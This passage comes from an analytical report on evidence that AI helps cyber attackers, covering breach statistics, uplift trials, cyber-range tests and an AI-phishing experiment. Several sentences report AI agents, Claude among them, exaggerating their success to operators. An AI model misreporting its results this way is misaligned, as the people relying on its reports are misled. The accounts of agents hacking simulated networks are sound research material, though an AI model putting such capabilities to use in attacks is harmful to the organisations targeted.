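The files also record failures, which public reports nearly always leave out. The agents saved every result, so the files show what the security software caught in each version of the malware and what the agents tried next. But the agents claimed near-universal success against that software in their notes, and Sophos's analysts thought the evidence did not fully support this. Claude had similarly exaggerated its success to the operators of GTG-1002. Attackers' files therefore need checking before anyone calculates a success rate from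 them. Sophos could fairly easily run every saved version against its own product to get a real success rate for one step of the attack chain.

Sophos estimates that the agents did in days what would have taken a human developer weeks. Nobody timed a human doing the same work, but the estimate is still more believable than most claims about speed because the files show exactly what the agents did.

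Public reports occasionally include both attempts and successes for a whole campaign. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (October 2026) described agents that attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 companies, with some of the break-ins costing roughly $50. If each company had one website, around 8% of the attempts succeeded. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026), apparently about the same campaign, attributes it to a Chinese-speaking hacker.

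If every attempt cost $50, including those that failed, the campaign would have cost about $60,000, or $600 for each company breached. That is still very cheap, but it is twelve times the figure in the IBTimes UK headline. The 8% success rate also isn't evidence of uplift unless we know how many of the same 1,200 websites an ordinary automated scanner, or the same hacker working by hand, could have broken into.

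## Verizon's 2026 breach statistics

Registers and misuse reports depend on someone noticing that an attacker used AI, but breach statistics don't. If AI made attackers much more successful, more companies would lose data and money, whether or not anyone could tell which attackers had used it. However, many other things also affect how often companies get hacked.

The best-known figures come from Verizon's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report. Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, police forces, government agencies and cyber insurers. Its analysts convert each case to a common format, remove the victim's name, and discard cases with too little detail. They define an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. An incident counts as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained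 data. The 2026 edition covers 31,861 incidents, of which 22,625 were breaches. It leaves out attacks that failed outright, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

Verizon's cases date from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. GTG-1002's espionage campaign falls inside that period, but most of the AI-run attacks in Miessler's register are from 2026. So even if the statistics showed no effect of AI, that would be weak evidence about the agents attackers use now.

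### What changed in a year

The table shows the series that bear most on attackers' success. Most of the figures also appear in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

| Measure | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Breaches that began with stolen credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Breaches that began with phishing | 16% | 16% |
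| Breaches that involved ransomware | 44% | 48% |
| Ransomware victims that didn't pay | 65% | 69% |
| Median ransom paid | $150,000 | $139,875 |
| Median time to fix a known exploited flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days |

The report's biggest news was that exploited flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in. Verizon notes that the share of breaches starting with exploited flaws has been growing since the 2024 edition. If that edition followed the report's usual calendar, its cases ended in October 2023, when the strongest public model was still the original GPT-4. So the rise began well before AI agents could do much hacking.

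Stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13% as the first step of a breach, partly because Verizon began listing pretexting separately this year. In pretexting, the attacker deceives someone in a live exchange, for example by phoning an employee and posing as the IT help desk. Without the new category, the figure for stolen credentials would have been 16%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports the drop without mentioning this change. Exploited flaws were a more common first step than stolen credentials under either method of counting, but attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches and exploited a flaw at some point in 32%.

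### A share is not a success rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of last year's 100 breaches began with an exploited flaw. This year, companies improve their login security, and the other 80 breaches drop to 45. Exploited flaws still account for 20 breaches, but their share rises from 20% to 31% because the total has fallen to 65.

The real change was probably less extreme. Phishing's share stayed at 16%, so in this example the number of phishing breaches would have fallen from 16 to about 10, and Verizon reports no sign of such a drop. Exploitation probably did increase, but the percentages alone can't show by how much.

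The number of breaches in the collection doesn't show whether AI helps attackers either. It rose 86%, from the 12,195 given in ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) to 22,625, but Verizon had also recruited more contributors and become better at collecting cases in bulk from large, public extortion and espionage campaigns.

Bulk collection can also change the percentages, because a single flaw can lead to many breaches. In the late summer of 2025, one gang used a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of programs for running a company, to break into more than 100 organisations. Adding about 1,950 breaches from campaigns like that to the previous year's collection would have been enough to raise the share involving exploited flaws from 20% to 31%. The collection grew by more than 10,000 breaches, but Verizon doesn't say how many came from bulk collection. Its margin of error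 of 0.9 percentage points covers only chance, not changes in who supplies the cases.

The mix of countries matters less. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 47% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, compared with 30% in North America, and Verizon has been trying to collect more cases from outside North America. But if the share of cases from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown from 20% to 40%, and North America's share had fallen by the same amount, the overall figure would have risen only from about 33% to 37%.

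Phishing's share of breaches can also stay flat while the number of phishing breaches rises. Suppose 16 of 100 breaches began with phishing. If AI led to 50% more breaches through every method of entry, there would be 150 breaches, and the 24 that began with phishing would still be 16%. Verizon therefore assumes that the other methods haven't improved as well when it suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful. Phishing may have become more effective while exploitation grew even faster.

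Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk expert who wrote an appendix to the Verizon report, warns that ransomware's 48% share doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. The figure covers only organisations that were breached, noticed the breach, and had their case reach one of the report's contributors.

### Companies patched more slowly

Slower patching is also a good explanation for the rise in exploitation, and it doesn't involve AI. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, and Verizon checked how quickly more than 13,000 organisations fixed the ones on their systems. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of flaws that organisations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%.

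Together, these changes suggest that the typical company was nearly twice as exposed as the year before. A company with 11 flaws that each stay open for 32 days has 352 flaw-days of exposure, while one with 16 flaws open for 43 days has 688. Multiplying medians like this is crude. With more exposure, attackers would have got in more often even if their skills and tools had stayed the same.

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* and CPO Magazine both pointed to slow patching and noted that the data end before the AI advances of 2026. The timing rules out the newest models as a cause, but not earlier ones, since some of the attackers Anthropic banned in 2025 had asked Claude for help exploiting flaws.

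Slow patching could itself be partly a result of AI. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue after learning that attackers have exploited it. If AI helped attackers exploit more flaws, the catalogue would grow, IT departments would fall behind, and the median time to a fix would rise. The catalogue would also grow if CISA got better at learning about attacks.

One way to separate the two would be to look only at companies that patched as quickly in 2025 as in 2024. If breaches through software flaws rose as much among them as overall, slower patching couldn't be the main reason for the rise. Verizon can't easily make this comparison because its breach cases are anonymous and can't be matched to the patching records, but an insurer that regularly scans its customers' systems could.

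### How the 31% became a figure about AI

Verizon's report gives no number for how many of the breaches involved AI. The link between AI and the 31% of breaches that start with an exploited flaw came from Verizon's press release on the day of publication, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which presented the figure with the phrase "in an AI world".

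Within hours, Reuters published *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026). Its opening sentence attributes the breaches to "AI-detected vulnerabilities", which adds a claim about how the flaws were found. Hackread reported in the headline of *Verizon DBIR* that AI helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches. ThaiCERT, the Thai government's cybersecurity team, repeated this in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks*. The security vendor Fortra (2026) called AI the "likely reason" for the 31%. In *Verizon DBIR*, the industry analyst DeCarlo (2026) wrote that attackers were using AI to "accelerate and improve the success" of their attacks, although Verizon's report has no success rates.

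These articles all retell the same report and its press release, so they don't corroborate one another. Hackread also quotes an executive who said the report "confirms" that AI has cut the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation from months to hours, a claim that also comes from the press release.

The press release has other mistakes. In it, Verizon says the success of mobile social engineering is "up 40%", which sounds like a trend, but the 40% in the full report compares two kinds of simulated attack in the same year. The median click rate was about 2% for phone calls and text messages and 1.4% for emails, and the figure for calls and texts comes from only 35 campaigns. Verizon also says in the press release that employees' use of "unapproved" AI tools tripled to 45%, but the 45% includes approved tools. Counting the promotional page that turned 15 techniques into "15%", Verizon's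 publicity contains three errors, two of which make AI look more alarming.

### From months to hours

The press release gives no data for the claim that attackers now exploit known flaws within hours instead of months, and Verizon's full report does not measure this over time. Other organisations track "time to exploit", usually as the number of days from a flaw's public disclosure to the first known attack that uses it. A fall in this number isn't straightforward to interpret.

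Suppose attackers first exploit three flaws disclosed in 2023 after 5, 20 and 400 days, an average of 142 days. Three flaws disclosed in 2025 follow the same pattern, but an analyst calculates their average at the end of that year, before the third attack has happened. The analyst gets 12.5 days, so the time to exploit seems to have fallen by 91%, although attackers haven't sped up. To avoid this error, the analyst would have to track each flaw for the same length of time, for instance by counting only attacks within 90 days of disclosure.

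Zero-days cause a different problem, because attackers exploit them before disclosure, which makes their time to exploit negative. If zero-days become more common, an average that includes them falls. That would mean that attackers were finding more flaws before the makers did, not that they were exploiting published flaws faster. Verizon's review of the year mentions an analysis from October 2025 in which attackers had exploited 29% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue before disclosure. One was in SAP's NetWeaver software, which a Russian ransomware gang and hackers with links to China exploited weeks before anyone announced the flaw. Better monitoring also lowers the average, because defenders then spot the first attack sooner.

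Even without AI, attackers could have achieved the shorter exploitation times that the NCSC noted in January 2024, for example by scanning the whole internet automatically or copying the working exploits that security researchers publish. AI may well have shortened those times further since then, but estimating by how much requires a comparison with the earlier trend.

If the claim were true, AI could cause many more breaches just by saving attackers time. In 2025, 60 to 70% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue were still open a week after scanners had detected them, and 35% were open after four weeks. If scanners detect a flaw soon after its disclosure, attackers who strike after one week find nearly twice as many systems open as those who strike after four. Attackers who strike within hours find roughly 50% more than those who strike after one week.

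But speed makes no difference for old flaws, and attackers still use many of them. Of the 1,526 flaws in the catalogue in February 2026, attackers had targeted 991 in the previous twelve months. Verizon classed nearly half of them as under persistent attack, which means attacks on 96% of days on average. Four in five of the persistently attacked flaws had been public since before 2024.

### Ransoms, costs and insurance claims

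Ransomware gangs want money, so ransom payments measure their success more directly than breaches do. Multiplying ransomware's share of breaches by the share of victims who paid gives a rough estimate of how many breaches ended in a payment. The result was 15.4% (44% × 35%) the year before and 14.9% (48% × 31%) in the latest year, which is practically no change. Even the drop in the share of victims who paid may be due to chance, because the latest figure comes from only 400 cases and has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

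The smaller median ransom isn't good evidence that gangs are earning less. Suppose three large companies pay $150,000 each. The next year, AI cuts the cost of attacks enough to make small firms profitable targets, and four of them pay $50,000 each while the three large companies pay the same as before. The median falls to $50,000, but the gangs' income rises from $450,000 to $650,000. About 96% of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew were organisations with up to 1,000 employees, so the median depends heavily on which small firms gangs attack. Verizon thinks gangs are under pressure from competitors and better-prepared victims. It also recalculated the medians for earlier years after new contributors joined, so medians from different editions aren't comparable.

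Verizon also compared the victims that gangs name in public with payments into the gangs' known cryptocurrency wallets. For the median gang, about 9% of the named victims had paid, compared with 31% among the 400 cases. Leak sites include false listings and omit some victims who pay quickly, and both lower the percentage.

Australia now has a better way to count ransom payments. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million have had to report any ransom payment to the government within 72 hours. If they comply, the government will have a nearly complete count. A fall in the count could still mean either fewer successful attacks or more victims refusing to pay, because only victims who pay have to report.

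IBM's yearly study of breach costs has newer data. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, it covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Average costs rose 18% in Germany, to $4.93 million, and 22% in South Africa, to $3.04 million. But the study averages only about 38 organisations in each of its 16 countries and regions, so a few expensive breaches can shift a national average. If IBM calculated the changes in dollars, a stronger euro would also make German breaches look more expensive. The study includes only organisations that had a breach, so it can't show whether breaches became more common. It also leaves out the very largest breaches, since none involved more than 115,380 records.

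Insurers can better judge whether breaches are becoming more common, because they know how many of their customers did not have one. If claims rise from 20 to 30 per 1,000 policies, breaches have become more common among those customers, whatever happens to the share that begins with phishing. An insurer would still have to check that it hadn't taken on riskier customers or started to pay for smaller losses. Several cyber insurers contribute cases to Verizon, but the combined data doesn't include how many customers they insure.

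### What AI's effect would look like

A general rise in breaches could have many causes, so a rise concentrated where AI helps most would be more convincing evidence that AI helps attackers. Some software flaws come with working exploit code that anyone can download, and AI should make very little difference there. It should make a big difference for flaws where an attacker has to write the code, which used to take rare skill.

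Suppose an insurer follows the same 10,000 companies before and after the release of a model that can write exploits. Breaches through flaws with no public exploit code rise 50%, while breaches through flaws with public code rise 5%. Slow patching wouldn't easily explain the difference, because the same IT departments patch both kinds of flaw. Better monitoring wouldn't either, unless it had improved for only one kind. The main remaining alternative would be that skilled attackers had started to sell their private exploits more widely at about the same time.

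Counting new flaws is much less useful. By 19 May 2026, the public list of software flaws already had more than 21,500 identifiers for that year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). But defenders also use AI to find flaws, and each one they report adds to that number.

If Verizon keeps to its calendar, the 2027 edition will cover November 2025 to October 2026, a period that includes most of the known AI-run attacks. If the 31% figure rises again, it will probably prompt more headlines about AI. The figure would be much more informative if Verizon also calculated it using only the contributors that supplied cases in both years, and reported how many different flaws attackers exploited as well as how many breaches resulted.

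## RAND's trial with 157 people and its repeat with AI agents

Unlike breach statistics, a randomised trial can separate AI's effect from everything else that changes from year to year. AISI commissioned one on hacking, and Aguirre and colleagues ran it for RAND between September 2025 and January 2026.

The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI, and the other half formed the control groups. Participants had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges made up three attack chains of differing difficulty. People with AI used it as a chatbot, so they had to carry out its suggestions themselves. The models, all available by August 2025, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and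 two versions of Claude.

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI, and the share of technical participants who finished was 5 points higher. The differences in how many people finished whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

Half of the AI users found that the model sometimes refused to answer, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. So the trial measured how much commercial chatbots helped people when safeguards were on. A criminal practised at making requests look innocent, or one running an open-weight model that refuses nothing, might have got more help.

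### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Small trials often fail this test even when the effect is real.

Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 8 without AI (20%) finished the easiest chain, compared with 15 with AI (38%). These numbers are invented, but they produce the same 18-point difference. The 95% interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from just below zero to about 37 points. The result isn't statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but a true effect of 36 points would fit the data about as well as no effect.

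A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If AI raised novices' success rate from 20% to 38%, a trial with 40 novices per group would detect the rise only about 43% of the time. Reaching 80% power, the usual target, would take nearly 100 novices per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% with the same power would take about 1,100 per group.

The significance of an 18-point rise also depends on the starting rate. An increase from 5% to 23% would more than quadruple the number of people who succeed, while an increase from 60% to 78% would raise it by less than a third. Forecasting successful attacks from this result requires the starting rate as well as the difference.

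The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less reliable. If each of the four groups had 40 people, the 13-point gap between their gains would have a margin of error of more than 20 points. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve. If 90% of them could finish the easiest chain without AI, AI could raise that rate by at most 10 points, however useful it was. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may level out differences in skill, as other studies have found, but they call their own evidence for this limited.

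On the harder chains, the finishing rate is a poor measure of AI's effect, because it would be zero in both groups even if AI took novices from a tenth of the way through a chain to three fifths. The results for individual questions are more informative and show that AI helped novices most at the start of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Professional criminals already have both, so this kind of help should matter less to them. It could still increase the number of attackers by keeping people going who would otherwise have given up.

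### The speed of those who finished

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they may partly reflect who finished. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but the people who finished with AI may differ from those who finished without it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 8 of 40 novices finish without AI, taking four hours each. With AI, eight equally able novices take two hours each, and seven weaker novices, who would never have finished alone, take six. The average time with AI is 3.9 hours, so AI seems to have saved almost no time, although it halved the time of everyone who would have finished anyway. Comparing only those who finish could also exaggerate AI's benefit, for instance if refusals made the slower novices give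 up and left only the fast ones among the AI group's finishers.

A better method is to include everyone and count people who run out of time as having taken at least eight hours. A biology trial did something similar and had many of the same difficulties as RAND's.

### A parallel from biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn a series of practical tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models, without the usual safety filters. The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

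This result is too imprecise to show whether AI helps or hinders novices. The success rate with AI divided by the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting novices' chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people per group. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Biology experts and forecasters with strong track records also overestimated the success rates, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

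Like RAND, Hong and colleagues found more signs of help in the intermediate steps. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps build on one another and a group that gets ahead early will probably stay ahead for several steps. When the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect, but it makes a tripling very unlikely.

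AI helped most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

AI seems to make a bigger difference when biology tasks involve only a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices answered about 5% of such tasks correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI as well. A novice can submit the AI's answer to a computer task but still has to do laboratory work by hand. Most hacking is done on a computer, so an AI agent could do it without the novice learning anything.

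### The repeat with Claude Code

In June 2026, RAND published a repeat of the trial with AI agents. Its researchers gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

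The repeat differed from the original trial in several ways. The models were newer, and they ran as agents, so there was no person to misunderstand their advice or lose patience. Any safeguards the newer models had didn't stop them from solving the challenges.

Some of the improvement probably came from using agents instead of chatbots. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* describes a test in mid to late 2025 in which two security companies, Irregular and Wiz, gave three models standard hacking tools. The resulting agents solved nine of ten challenges based on real incidents. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also in RAND's trial. The challenges differed from RAND's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that RAND's participants were struggling with models that could have done much more on their own.

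Agent software also affects results. In Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a public ranking of agents on hacking tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 59.3% in Claude Code and 42% in another program. To find out how much of the change between the trial and its repeat came from the models, RAND could run one of its 2025 models as an agent in software comparable to Claude Code, and let people use Opus 4.6 as a chatbot.

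RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve all the challenges in under an hour, without hacking expertise. That is a reasonable inference, but the repeat wasn't a second randomised trial. RAND didn't assign novices to work with or without Claude Code. Researchers ran the agent, and they knew the challenges and could recognise a stuck process. A real novice might not notice that the agent had stopped working, or might believe a false report of success, like those Claude gave the operators of GTG-1002.

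In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same system. The human participants presumably didn't have this head start, so comparing times and costs requires some care. RAND treats the case as a warning that agents could build on earlier break-ins that a company hasn't fully cleaned up.

Still, the repeat is better evidence of a large effect than the trial is of a small one. Randomisation matters most when an effect is small enough that luck or differences between people could explain it. Both are weak explanations when people almost never finish a challenge in eight hours and an agent finishes it in one hour. The main uncertainty is how far the result applies beyond RAND's challenges.

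### A contest in which teams chose their tools

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, has published a much larger comparison of people with and without AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. With 1,078 teams, the contest had far more statistical power than RAND's trial, but that doesn't make the comparison fair, because the teams chose whether to use AI.

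Suppose that half of the 120 AI teams are strong, but only 100 of the 958 other teams are. Strong teams solve 20 challenges and weak teams solve 4, whether or not they use AI. The AI teams then average 12 challenges and the others about 5.7. AI appears to have more than doubled performance, although it made no difference in this example. Adding more teams with the same mix would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

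Comparing teams at the same skill level would help, and Hack The Box did separate its results by level. But teams at the same level can still differ in how hard they try. A team that set up AI agents probably intends to compete seriously, while some human-only teams may have signed up and solved a challenge or two for fun.

Hack The Box also reports several different ratios. According to MSP Channel's *AI vs. human*, AI teams produced 1.4 times as much within a set time across all teams, and up to 4.1 times as much among elite teams. Their solve rate was 3.2 times as high across all participants, but only 1.7 times that of the top human-only teams. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* presents these findings to heads of corporate security, who are potential customers for its training.

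Hack The Box found that experienced teams gained most from AI and that less-skilled teams did worse with it, roughly the opposite of RAND's pattern on its easiest chain. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by security researchers at Cisco Talos, reports something similar to Hack The Box's finding among real malicious users. Novices could build malicious tools with AI but had limited success, while advanced users built "astonishing capabilities". However, Talos could see only what people did with AI. Advanced users would have built better tools than novices without it too, so the observation doesn't show who gained more.

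These findings may be compatible. Novices have the most to gain on easy tasks, which experts can already do, while experts may gain more on hard tasks because they can tell when the AI is wrong. RAND's repeat complicates both patterns, since the user's skill matters much less when an agent solves the whole task.

### From practice targets to real ones

RAND's challenges had no active defenders, whereas a real company has people and software looking for intruders. Suppose an agent tries 200 passwords before it finds one that works. On a practice machine, the 199 failures cost a few cents. At a well-run company, the tenth failure might lock the account and alert someone who disconnects the attacker. An agent that is fast but easy to detect could therefore do very well in RAND's test and badly in a real attack. RAND calls for tests with active defenders, but warns that they are much more expensive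 and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. Defenders can also use AI, which a test of attackers alone doesn't measure.

In other ways, the challenges may have been harder than real crime. Participants had eight hours to break into a particular system, whereas a criminal can spend weeks, ask other criminals for help, and switch to an easier victim.

RAND's participants also worked with permission. They didn't have to hide their identity, choose a victim, negotiate a ransom or launder the money, so the trial can't show whether AI helps with any of those tasks. Phishing experiments are more realistic in one respect, because the emails can go to people's own work inboxes.

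Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues about uplift studies raised similar problems. In studies of dangerous misuse, researchers can't recruit the people they most want to know about, so they use students or professionals, whose motives are different. One expert on a cybersecurity study worried that its tasks might not be realistic enough, in which case "who cares about the uplift". Another pointed out that even if AI doesn't help with one route to a harmful goal, it may still help with routes nobody tested.

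A short trial may also underestimate how much AI helps criminals who use a chatbot every day, because they have had far more practice than the participants. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training. An expert at an AI company thought that a complete beginner would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools.

Control groups can cheat, since AI models are easy to open in a browser. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate would then be 25%, and the measured uplift would shrink from 20 points to 15. Some researchers block AI websites on participants' computers. Others offer an amnesty at the end, so that people who broke the rules can admit it and the researchers can exclude their data.

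The published trials may not be typical either. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their experts, who didn't expect to publish three of them because of security or commercial secrecy. If researchers are more likely to withhold a study when it finds that AI is dangerously helpful, the published ones will underestimate uplift.

### What the strongest models can do alone

Trials with people are slow, so most evidence about the newest models comes from tests of what they can do alone. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker must work through machine by machine. One of them is The Last Ones, the 32-step company network on which AISI compared open-weight and closed models. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), AISI found that the average number of completed steps rose nearly sixfold in eighteen months.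 Giving a model ten times the budget, which takes no technical skill, improved its results by up to 59%.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes the first models to solve Zero Energy, a much harder range than The Last Ones. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security and no planted route in. The table shows how quickly results on the two ranges have changed.

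| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | The Last Ones | 1.7 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | 9.8 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | whole range in 6 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | never solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | solved in every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | solved in every completed run |

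*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models studied how the network's protocols worked, formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

AISI also listed many caveats. It had turned off the models' safeguards, as well as a Windows password protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The network ran automated security software, but no human or AI responded to alerts. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines that AISI had expected them to break into first. However, finding and using that mistake took skill, and real networks are full of such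 mistakes.

One pass-or-fail test can also make progress look more sudden than it is. The result on Zero Energy went from complete failure with GPT-5.6 Sol to complete success with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on many separate tasks that involve attacking current, real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy tasks and from 15% to 30% on the medium ones. That is a big improvement in one generation, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium tasks.

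The NCSC responded to the new results with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title fairly describes what the models can do, but AISI didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker, which must depend on the attacker. A state's best hackers might have got through Zero Energy by themselves, in which case the model would save them time and money. A novice would almost certainly have failed, so a model that succeeds every time would account for nearly all of their success. To measure this, AISI would need to have people attempt the same network without AI.

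### Better at finding flaws, or just looking harder?

The argument over Claude Mythos Preview already centred on the gap between what a model can do and its effect in practice. Anthropic released the model only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking skills, which sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

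Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks for exploiting flaws into a single scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval is wide, from three to thirteen months, but even a three-month lead supports the claim of a real jump. Some of the confusion arose because people tested an earlier version of the model, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Several older benchmarks were also too easy for both models to show a difference.

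The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, although it looked more dramatic. Among 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so these organisations may have searched far more. A hypothetical team that went from finding 10 flaws in 1,000 hours to finding 36 in 3,600 hours would have increased its total by 260% without getting any better at searching.

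Epoch AI's best counterexample was curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one, but the result suggests that earlier models could already find many of the flaws credited to Mythos.

Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at a record rate for months, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that a comparable rise in attacks had not yet appeared. Perhaps defenders had fixed the flaws in time, attackers lacked access to the best models, or nobody had yet noticed the attacks.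 The lack of a visible surge is evidence against the most alarming predictions for summer 2026, but it is weak evidence about the models that followed.

### Trials that go out of date within months

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026 and its repeat on 25 June. For the four weeks in between, the best public evidence about uplift in hacking was a trial whose main result no longer described the tools anyone could buy. The result was out of date because recruiting people, running the sessions and reviewing the results takes months, and the models improved in that time, not because the trial was badly designed.

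AISI has estimated how fast models are improving at hacking by tracking the length of the tasks they can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of the tasks models could complete would have more than tripled between the start of RAND's trial and its publication.

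Models can even change during a trial. Hong and colleagues' participants got access to GPT-5 partway through, so the trial measured the effect of whatever the leading companies offered that summer. An expert in Paskov and colleagues' study had noticed that a model began refusing more requests after an update. Researchers can't fix this by rerunning the trial on each new model, as they could with a benchmark, because they would have to recruit new people every time.

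The control group's results should stay useful for longer, since people without AI don't improve every few months. Researchers could test each new agent on the same challenges and compare its results with the control group's, as RAND's repeat effectively did. This comparison becomes less reliable over the years, because it gets harder to find people who work without AI. It also leaves out the novice who has to use the agent.

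A trial with real novices could now be very small, at least for the harder chains. If all five novices with Claude Code finished a harder chain and none of five without it did, chance alone would produce a split that clean less than 1% of the time. Five people are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the true rate with the agent could be as low as about 50%. But RAND could run a trial this small in a few days and repeat it whenever a much stronger model came out.

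## The phishing experiment behind the 54% click rate

In an experiment that sent phishing emails to people's real inboxes, 54% of recipients clicked the link in an email written by AI, a figure that Microsoft and many journalists have repeated. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) first reported it in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or group. A journal published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, in February 2026.

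The researchers assigned 101 people by chance to four groups and sent each person one email:

- **Ordinary scam:** a reworked scam email that advertised a research workshop with a fee.
- **Human experts:** an invitation to apply for a research project, supposedly from an eminent academic.
- **AI alone:** a personal email by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on a profile that GPT-4o had compiled by searching the web.
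- **AI with human help:** the same, except that two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text.

The group sizes below are the ones that fit the published click rates. The intervals use the same statistical method as the error bars in the paper.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval | Minutes per email | Other costs per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% | 15 | $0.01 |
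| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% | 30 | $0.01 |
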